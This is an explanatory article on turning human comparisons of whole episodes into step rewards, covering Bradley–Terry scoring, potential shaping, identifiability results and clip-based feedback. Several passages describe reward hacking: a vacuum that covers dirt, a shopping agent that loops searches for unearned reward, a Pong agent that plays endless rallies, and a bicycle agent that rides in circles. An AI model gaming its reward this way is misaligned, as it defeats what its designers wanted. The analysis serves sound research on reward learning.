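# Turning human comparisons of whole episodes into rewards for single steps

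## What a comparison of two episodes records

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In chess, the rules supply the reward. No such rules exist for tidying a kitchen or handling a stranger's online shopping, so researchers often have a person watch two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Robotics researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning, and developers of language models call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. The person judges each attempt as a whole, but the agent has to learn which of its individual decisions to repeat. Every method for working this out from the person's judgment adds an assumption that the person never stated, and the methods differ mostly in which assumption they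 add.

### The terms, with an example

For example, a shopping agent, a language model that uses a web shop on a customer's behalf, might make two attempts at the same request. In episode A, it searches, opens the right product, picks a size and buys it. In episode B, it takes the same steps but opens the wrong product. People who see both episodes prefer A 88% of the time.

An episode, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. A step is one decision by the agent, such as a click, a search query or a robot's motor command. For a language model, it is sometimes a whole turn of conversation or one step of written reasoning. The state is the agent's situation when it takes a step, such as the page of search results it sees. The policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

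A step reward is the number the agent receives for one step during training. The episode score is a single number for how good the whole episode is. In the textbook setting, described in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), the score, or "return", is the sum of the discounted step rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Methods that learn from human preferences mostly don't discount. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) found that all the approaches that add up step rewards set γ to 1, because the person comparing episodes should not have to think about decay. The sum still stays finite because the episodes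 are finite.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Suppose episode A scores 2, episode B scores 0, and the policy opens the right product half the time and always does the same thing at the other three steps. The page of search results is then worth 1 on average, so opening the right product has an advantage of +1 and opening the wrong one −1. Searching, picking a size and buying all have an advantage of 0. Some methods instead use the optimal advantage, which compares an action with the best one available, so opening the right product gets 0 and opening the wrong one −2.

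An outcome reward comes once, at the end, for the result. This is the usual arrangement for language-model agents. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes an episode as a series of turns, each with a stretch of thinking, an action and an observation, followed by a final answer that earns either 0 or 1. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the very last token of the episode carries the reward and every earlier token gets zero. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

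When no program can check the result, a network trained to predict human judgments, called a reward model, can supply the reward instead. Any such substitute is open to reward hacking, which means earning high reward without serving the goal the reward was meant to express. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up.

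### From a preference to a number

Most reward models turn preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If S(A) and S(B) are the two episode scores, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{S(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(A) - S(B))}}$$

Turned around, the formula makes the difference in scores equal to the log-odds of the preference:

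$$S(A) - S(B) = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

For the shopping agent, the gap between A and B is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. An even split would give 0, a 73% preference about 1, and a 95% preference about 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which reported the first large experiment of this kind with human comparisons, likens the scores to Elo ratings, which use the same model in chess. On the Elo scale, the gap is roughly 350 points.

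The formula uses only the difference between the two episodes' scores, so scores of 2 and 0 fit the judgments exactly as well as 7 and 5. Setting episode B's score to 0 was a convention.

The difference of 2 comes from the 12% of viewers who picked B, because a single viewer's choice of A shows only the direction of the preference. If everyone had picked A, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, and in practice something else, such as a limit on the network or a penalty on large values, would have to keep it finite. The model therefore estimates strength of preference from the rate of disagreement, and its estimate is the same whether the dissenters wanted something different or just weren't paying attention.

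Christiano and colleagues account for inattention by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model can then predict a preference of at most 95%, and the same 88% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 2.5 instead of 2. The score difference inferred for the same two episodes therefore depends on an assumption about the judges.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons happen under similar conditions. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RoboArena*, which uses human preferences to rank robot policies across many tasks. If a task is so hard that both robots fail, or so easy that both succeed, people's choices reveal little about which policy is better, and the plain Bradley–Terry model treats such effects as noise. Their model adds parameters for the task's difficulty and for how well each policy suits it, and it ranked the policies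 more accurately. The shopping example avoids the problem because both episodes start from the same request. Different starting points also make it harder to assign credit, because if one episode began in an easier situation, the preference might reflect the situation and not anything the agent did. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between whole episodes with different starting states.

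### Why ask about whole episodes

Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks for which a reward is hard to write by hand, since it has to be a function of the robot's sensors. If the reward only roughly captures the task, the agent will often satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but not for a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. They can usually still recognise a good attempt. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

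Wirth and colleagues call preferences between whole episodes arguably the least demanding kind for the judge, and they found them to be the most widely used. To say which of two actions is better in a given state, they point out, the judge has to know the long-term outcome of each. Comparing two states is slightly easier, but the judge still has to predict what the agent will do next, which isn't necessary when both episodes are finished.

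Even an expert with plenty of time cannot judge some steps in isolation. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that books the correct flight but never updates the schedule and budget that depend on it, so the job is incomplete. A judge who looked only at the booking would approve it, and would have no step to mark as wrong for the missing updates.

Whole-episode comparisons capture things that other measures miss, but they do not show what a preference was based on. In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities ran two robot policies back to back on a task of their own choosing, without knowing which policy was which. They gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100 and then said which run they preferred. They regularly gave both runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. Atreya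 and colleagues say that a progress score loses this information, which seems right. But they also let the evaluators decide what to base a preference on. A score difference of 2 between the shopping episodes could similarly come mostly from the product and partly from how long the agent took to find it, and the answer "A" does not separate the two.

### One judgment, many steps

A judge who compares whole episodes doesn't have to rate each step, so the algorithm is left with the hard part of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. This problem is called credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the vast number of decisions behind it. Luck is part of the difficulty, because an agent that clicks on search results at random will sometimes open the right product, and the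 resulting episode looks just like one in which it read the descriptions.

The crudest solution is to credit every step equally, as much of the current training of language-model agents does. Give each step of episode A a credit of +1 and each step of episode B a credit of −1. If the agent typed the same query both times, the credits for searching cancel out, as they should. Opening the right product gains and opening the wrong one loses, which is also correct. Picking a size in episode B, however, gets −1 even if the size was the one the customer asked for. (Whether the purchase in B deserves its −1 is debatable, since the agent could still have gone back.)

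Good episodes cause the opposite error. Suppose that in another attempt the agent opens the wrong product, reads the page, goes back, then opens the right one and buys it. The customer gets the right item, people like the episode, and the detour earns as much credit as the purchase. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and complained that when an attempt at a maths problem reaches the right answer, training reinforces every wrong turn along the way.

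Giving every step equal credit can work. Pointless detours are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so the errors tend to average out over enough episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on how long they are.

Real episodes are far longer than four steps. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which simulated robots do household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes one of the entries, counts 20,000 episodes and 211 million frames in the human demonstrations, or about 10,500 frames per episode. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) gives their average duration as 351.54 seconds, just under six minutes. Frame counts can overstate the number of decisions, because a robot policy may issue its motor commands in batches. In *Foresight* (2026), successful episodes of four BEHAVIOR tasks averaged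 427 calls to the policy and 8,557 simulator steps, with each call covering 20 steps. Setting mousetraps, the longest of the four tasks, averaged 13,657 simulator steps.

Language-model agents take fewer steps, but each one is larger. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the range at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang notes that at that length, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

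To estimate roughly how episode length weakens the signal about each step, suppose that each of n steps adds an independent and equally variable amount to the episode score. Each step then accounts for 1/n of the variation in the score, and the rest is noise when judging that step. The share is a quarter with four steps, about 1.6% with 64 turns, and about a quarter of one percent with 427 policy calls. To measure one step's effect equally well, the number of episodes has to grow in proportion to n. Zhang reaches a similar result from the variance of the training update, which grows with the number of turns, and estimates that at 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. Both calculations are only rough guides, because real steps are not independent, and in the shopping example one step out of four makes the whole difference.

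Measuring information instead of noise leads to the same conclusion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit, and carries a full bit only if the agent succeeds half the time. That is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning, and less than one per million for the longest agent tasks at the time. A human comparison also carries at most one bit, since it gives one binary answer for two episodes. When people prefer A 88% of the time, the answer carries about 0.53 bits. The essay adds that these figures are upper limits on what an agent could learn, and that some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing which product to open is presumably very useful to a shopping agent, but the answer "A is better" doesn't identify the step that made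 A better.

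## Why episode comparisons leave step rewards undetermined

People who compare the two shopping episodes supply a single number, the score difference of 2. Training needs seven: one for the search that both episodes share, and one for each of the three later steps in each episode. Many sets of seven numbers produce the same difference. Here are three, with the steps in the order search, open a product, pick a size, buy:

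| Name | Episode A (right product) | Sum of A | Episode B (wrong product) | Sum of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase rewards | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Choice rewards | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Search rewards | 5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 2 |

All three sets of rewards fit the judgments equally well, and asking another thousand people the same question would not show which set is right. The comparison contains no evidence favoring the choice rewards, although most readers will find them the most sensible, judging from what they know about shopping, because the episodes first differ when the agent opens a product. The agent made the same search in both episodes, which makes the search rewards look absurd but also keeps the data from ruling them out, because whatever a shared step earns cancels when one score is subtracted from the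 other.

### Potential shaping

A single transformation turns any of these sets into any other. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who had a different problem in mind. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, a practice called reward shaping, and they need to know which extras leave the best behaviour unchanged. The answer starts with a function Φ that gives every state a number, its potential. When a step takes the agent from state s to state s′, potential shaping replaces the reward r with

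$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to a state with a lower one. The potential at the end of the episode is 0.

To see what this does to an episode score, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, set γ to 1, and add up the new rewards:

$$S' = S + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

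Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, leaving

$$S' = S + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = S - \Phi(s_0)$$

The scores of all episodes that begin in s₀ therefore shift by the same amount, so the differences between scores do not change, and neither do the predicted preferences. This also holds with discounting, because the factor γ in the formula makes neighbouring terms cancel in the discounted sum.

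For the shopping agent, these potentials convert the purchase rewards into the other two sets:

| State | Φ giving the choice rewards | Φ giving the search rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Search page (start) | 0 | −5 |
| Results page | 0 | 0 |
| Right product's page | 2 | 1 |
| Right product, size picked | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong product, with or without a size | 0 | 0 |
| End of episode | 0 | 0 |

With the potentials in the middle column, opening the right product earns 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, picking a size earns 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, and buying earns 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. With those in the right-hand column, the search earns 0 + 0 − (−5) = 5, opening the right product earns 1, picking a size earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and buying earns 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. In episode B, only the reward for the search changes, from 0 to 5. Both episodes' scores rise by 5 because the start has a potential of −5.

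Shaping also preserves the best policies. Klassen (2016) gives a short proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides on the 1999 paper. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped one. In any state, every action's value drops by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Without discounting, the proof needs an end state with a potential of 0 that the agent is certain to reach eventually under any policy.

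Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that is safe in every environment. With any other addition, a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't rule out that a worse policy will look best.

A particularly useful potential is the value of each state under the best possible play. If we ignore the option of going back, this value is 2 in every state on the way to the right product and 0 once the agent has opened the wrong one. Applying this potential to the purchase rewards gives every step of A a reward of 0 and opening the wrong product a reward of −2, which are the optimal advantages of those steps. So the comparison doesn't determine whether to reward the right choice or punish the wrong one. Klassen points out that this potential would make learning easy, since every state would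 then have a value of 0 under the best play. But computing it requires already knowing the best play.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

More varied comparisons can narrow down the possible step rewards, but they cannot single out one set. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how far the comparisons can narrow them down in an idealised setting. The environment is fixed and has finitely many states and actions, and future rewards are discounted. Judges compare every possible pair of episodes so often that the learner knows each preference probability exactly. Those probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a known level of noise.

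For complete episodes, the comparisons then determine the reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, which is always the case if there is only one starting state. The other is any change to the rewards of steps the agent can never reach.

Episode comparisons cannot rule out shaping because of the cancellation above. The harder half of the proof shows that shaping is the only ambiguity left. Suppose two reward functions give scores that differ by the same constant on every episode. When episodes follow the same route to a reachable state and then continue differently, the route contributes the same amount to that difference each time. The gap between the two reward functions over the continuation must therefore be the same for every continuation, so it depends only on the state and is the potential.

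In theory, comparing fragments, which are pieces of an episode of any length, is far more informative than comparing whole episodes. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step, with no ambiguity from shaping. The proof compares a fragment of one step with an empty fragment, which scores 0, so the log-odds of the preference give the step's reward once the noise level is known. For the search rewards to be right, 99.3% of people would have to prefer a clip of the agent searching to no clip at all, and it is hard to see how they would understand that choice.

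If every comparison instead shows two clips of the same length, some ambiguity returns, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both clips' total rewards by the same amount. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats this shift as an identifiability problem and reports that certain pairs of segments help reduce it. The constant matters whenever the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Adding 1 to each step's reward encourages a shopping agent to take longer, while subtracting 1 encourages it to finish quickly, perhaps by buying the wrong shoes.

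Under the idealised conditions, the ambiguity left by complete episodes doesn't harm an agent that only needs the best policy. Shaping lowers every policy's expected score by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, because the agent can't influence where it starts. Shaping changes neither the ranking of policies nor the advantage of any action. Rewards on unreachable steps don't matter because the agent never receives them.

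This result depends on the noise in people's answers. Suppose everyone prefers a perfect pair of shoes to an acceptable pair, and an acceptable pair to nothing. If the perfect pair scores 2 and nothing scores 0, the acceptable pair could score 1.5 or 0.5, and the unanimous judgments would fit both. Now let the agent choose between a shop that certainly has the acceptable pair and one that has the perfect pair half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble scores 1 on average, so the agent should refuse it if the acceptable pair scores 1.5 and take it if the acceptable pair scores 0.5. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are less informative than noisy ones, and in some environments are insufficient for finding the best policy. Asking people to compare gambles over episodes would reveal how strongly they prefer one episode to another, up to the overall scale.

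Changing the environment causes a different problem. If the shop adds a new page after training, steps that were once unreachable become possible, and no comparison has constrained their rewards. Those rewards depend almost entirely on how the network happens to generalise, so they may favour the wrong policies. Potential shaping doesn't carry this risk, because it preserves the best policies in any environment.

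### The loop that nobody compared

Even if the shop doesn't change, the compared episodes can lack steps that the agent could take. Suppose that a reward model has learned the search rewards from comparisons of episodes in which the agent never returned from the results page to the search page. By the shaping formula, the reward for that return should be Φ(search page) − Φ(results page) = −5 − 0 = −5. A search followed by a return would then have a total reward of 0, as under the purchase rewards. But the comparisons don't train the model to output −5 for the return. If it outputs 0 instead, the agent gains another 5 each time it repeats the search.

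With a limit of 50 steps, the agent's best plan is to search and return 24 times, search once more, and use its last step to open the right product. That earns 126. Stopping one round earlier to buy the product earns 122, and buying it in the first four steps earns 7. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never buys anything, even though the reward model fits every comparison in its training data perfectly. If returning carried the correct penalty and the last page's potential were subtracted when time ran out, the first plan would earn 5.

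The choice rewards have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Opening the right product pays 2, so leaving its page should cost 2, and if the data never show the agent leaving, it can open the page again and again. The purchase rewards escape because buying ends the episode. This is an awkward result for credit assignment: the rewards that best match a person's account of what went right are open to exploitation here, while the crude reward at the end is not. (Learned advantages can create loops of their own, and researchers have measured this sort of exploitation in trained agents.)

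Designers made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand, long before reward models. In an example from Klassen, a bicycle has to move along a row of positions to a goal with a reward of 100, and each move has a reward of −1. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 per round trip for as long as the ride lasts. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to each move's reward, a move back gives −4 and a round trip loses 2, as it did originally. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in a 1998 experiment, when they rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for riding towards its goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around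 the starting point. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that are not based on changes in potential.

For the shopping agent, one new kind of comparison would expose the error. People would compare A with an episode C, in which the agent searches, goes back, searches again and then buys the right product. The faulty model scores C at 12 and A at 7, so it predicts that 99.3% of people will prefer C. If people are in fact indifferent, fitting their answers lowers the reward for going back to −5. If they dislike the wasted time, the reward falls further. But this comparison corrects the reward for only one link, and a real website has thousands of links.

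*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this kind of ambiguity the primary obstacle to using learned rewards more widely, because the recovered reward may differ from the intended one and fail in use. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) starts by describing all the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold for all of them.

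### Learning a good policy anyway

An agent can do well without knowing the true step rewards if it handles gaps in its data sensibly. When the comparisons are fixed in advance, its main option is to be cautious. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case score across those functions. In the shop, one candidate function might give no penalty for returning to the search page, while another deducts 10. Under the second, each loop loses 5 overall, so the cautious agent avoids it. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the method scores each policy relative to a reference set of episodes. If those episodes come from the data, the agent should do at least about as well as the policy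 that produced them.

The guarantee requires the data to cover the policy the agent is trying to match, which in the worst case means covering its whole episodes. Whole episodes are hard to cover. If the right action at each of 20 steps is twice as likely under a good policy as in the data, the whole sequence is about a million times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general. In some cases, collecting more comparisons never shrinks the error, even if the true score is a sum of step rewards.

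*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) also assumes that scores are sums of step rewards, but finds that covering each step is sufficient. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because the data differ. Ren and Xie draw both episodes of every pair independently from the same policy, whereas the negative result allows two different sources and requires only one of them to cover the good policy. Intuitively, if the agent always picks the right size when it opens the right product, sums can't separate the rewards of the two steps, but a policy that varies its choices at each step will sometimes make one choice without the other.

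Even in this easier setting, learning from whole-episode labels takes many episodes. For episodes of H steps, Ren and Xie show that learning from a numerical score for each episode takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H, which would be 64 for a 64-turn software task, appears even in a simple chain with two actions and no randomness in how states follow one another, so it comes purely from combining H rewards into one label. With preferences, the number of episodes needed scales with H in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

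Those constants can be large. In the guarantee from Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows with the square of κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. With the Bradley–Terry formula, κ is about 9.5 if scores differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. When the gap is that large, nearly everyone picks the better episode, so people's answers are almost the same for a gap of 9 as for a gap of 10.

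Recovering step rewards from episode comparisons also depends heavily on the assumption that an episode's score is the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the score is a product of zeros and ones. Any method that learns from a fixed set of outcome labels may then need on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps, or about a million episodes for 20 steps. Almost every episode in the data fails, and a failure doesn't show which step caused it.

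An agent that can choose what to show the judge can do better by testing the doubtful cases. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove that one-bit comparisons of whole episodes are then enough to learn a near-optimal policy. In each round, the learner picks two policies, runs each for one episode, and finds out only which episode the judge prefers. It estimates the scoring rule from all the answers so far and discards policies that are clearly worse than others. From the rest, it picks the two whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. If the learner can't yet rule out looping through the search page as the best policy, it has reason to try it, and the judge's answers will show that other policies are better.

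The proof bounds regret, the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one. If the learner knows how actions change the state, the bound over T rounds grows roughly as d√T, where d is the number of features that describe an episode. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the learner must also learn the effects of its actions, the bound gains terms that grow with episode length and the number of states and actions, but it still grows with the number of rounds only as √T.

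These results rest on several assumptions. The sets of states and actions are finite, and all episodes have the same length. The learner knows the features of every episode in advance, the score is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The features and weights have known maximum sizes. The assumption about features is probably the hardest to meet in practice. If no feature measures how often the agent repeats a search, the learner can't learn to penalise repeated searches, however many comparisons it receives.

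The score in *Dueling RL* does not have to break down into step rewards, so the learner can find a good policy without assigning credit to individual steps. It searches through complete policies, including ones whose actions depend on everything that has happened so far. The number of these policies grows faster than exponentially, so the search is workable in a proof but not in a web shop. The 2026 paper *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* cites a more practical approach, a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, reduces learning from preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards.

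## Comparing short segments

The simplest way to narrow down which steps people liked is to show them less of the episode at a time. If a person prefers one two-second clip to another, the reason should lie in those two seconds. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 system around such comparisons, and their formula for turning them into step rewards became the standard one. But people who watch a clip also think about what will happen after it ends, which the formula doesn't account for.

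### From clips to step rewards

The system trains a policy and a reward model side by side. The reward model is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and action at one step and outputs a reward for that step. Training repeats five operations, which in practice run in parallel:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software records what it does.
2. The software cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the recordings and forms ten times as many pairs as it will use. Three copies of the reward model, each trained on a different random sample of the earlier answers, predict which clip a person would prefer. The software keeps the pairs on which the copies disagree most.
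3. A person watches each pair and picks a clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
4. The reward model adjusts its step rewards so that their sums over the clips predict the answers better.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the average of the three copies' rewards.

To fit the rewards, the system applies the Bradley–Terry formula to clips instead of episodes. If r̂(o, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a after observing o, the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is

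$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the rewards in two clips add up to 1.5 and 0.5, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks that clip and 1.31 if they pick the other. Either way, training pushes the rewards of all the steps in a clip by the same amount, because the formula uses only their sum. The model can learn different rewards for these steps only because similar steps appear in many other clips, alongside different steps.

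Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the constant discussed in the previous section, so the system rescales the rewards to an average of zero. Christiano and colleagues also removed the agent's control over when an episode ends. When a simulated robot falls over, the episode continues and the robot receives a penalty, and an agent playing a video game gets no signal when it loses a life. They said they did this because endings reveal information about the task, but the change also made the constant harmless.

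### What a few hours of answers achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body walk. The judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 of their answers per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, which the experimenters knew but hid from the system. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from the true reward to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged robot. There, human answers were more efficient, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

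Results were more uneven in seven Atari games, where agents learned from 5,500 human answers per game. The agents learned a good deal in most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so it gets little useful feedback from the score. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the same algorithm trained on the score.

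Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. In some tasks, picking pairs by disagreement worked worse than picking them at random.

It mattered much more that people kept answering as the agent improved. When the system collected all its answers at the start of training, the agent that played Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Instead, it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips came from a beginner, so they presumably showed plenty of missed balls and few winning shots. Nobody had compared one of these long rallies with a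 won point, much as nobody had compared the shopping agent's trips back to the search page. If people keep answering, the rallies appear in the clips they compare, and the reward model can learn how people judge them.

### How long a clip should be

Comparing single frames worked badly. On the robot tasks, it would have taken many more comparisons to match the results from clips. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame, so the best length depends on how fast people can judge them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments that used whole episodes, in less than ten times the human time.

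There is also a mathematical case for short segments, although it has little to do with locating the good steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give the learner one piece of feedback on each. In one version, the feedback is a yes or no whose probability follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model. The total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy then contains the factor

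$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step. A matching lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid this factor. For 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, it is about 22,000 with one verdict per episode and 2.7 with ten. (Another factor grows with the square root of m, but that costs little by comparison.)

In the other version, the learner receives a noisy sum of the rewards in each segment, and the number of segments hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had found the same contrast in environments with a small, finite set of states. So cutting the episode up helps because the feedback is yes-or-no. When totals are large, nearly every answer is the same, as with the large score differences in the previous section, and shorter segments keep the totals small. Liu and colleagues also analyzed letting the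 algorithm choose where to cut, and found nothing better than equal lengths.

These results assume that each verdict depends only on the rewards inside the segment. Simulated judges are built to work this way, but it is harder to get people to judge only what happens in the segment.

### What happens after the clip

Suppose two clips each show the shopping agent opening a product page and picking a size, but only in the first clip is it the right product. Both clips end before the purchase. The purchase rewards give 2 for buying the right product and 0 for everything else, so both clips score 0 and the formula predicts that judges will split evenly. But anyone who knows what the customer wanted will favour the first clip. If 88% of judges do, the reward model has to give that clip's two steps a total reward about 2 higher than the other clip's, which in effect moves the reward from the purchase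 to the choice of product.

That helps with credit assignment as long as the judges foresee the consequences correctly, but they can't always do so. For example, a clip of the office agent from the first section booking its flight would look faultless.

In Enduro, judges looked ahead by rewarding progress that had not yet changed the score. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites the 2017 results as evidence that people choose partly by the rewards they expect after the clip. If so, the standard formula does not match how people judge clips.

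### Partial return and regret

The standard formula assumes that people go by partial return, the sum of the true step rewards inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. (In the previous section, the word meant a learner's total shortfall over training.) Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ that runs from state s₀ to state s_k is

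$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big]$$

The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to what it could still earn afterwards. The two models then predict

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\Big)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

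where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short paths on a grid where every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Both paths have two moves and so a partial return of −2, which means the partial-return model predicts an even split. But one path heads toward the goal and the other away from it. If both start five moves from the goal, V* at the start is −5. The good path ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad path ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the good path.

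The other example makes partial return look worse. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that is about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Partial return scores the first clip higher, because the scrape is penalised and the crash happens after the first clip ends.

When luck plays a role, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of the optimal advantages in the clip with the sign reversed:

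$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

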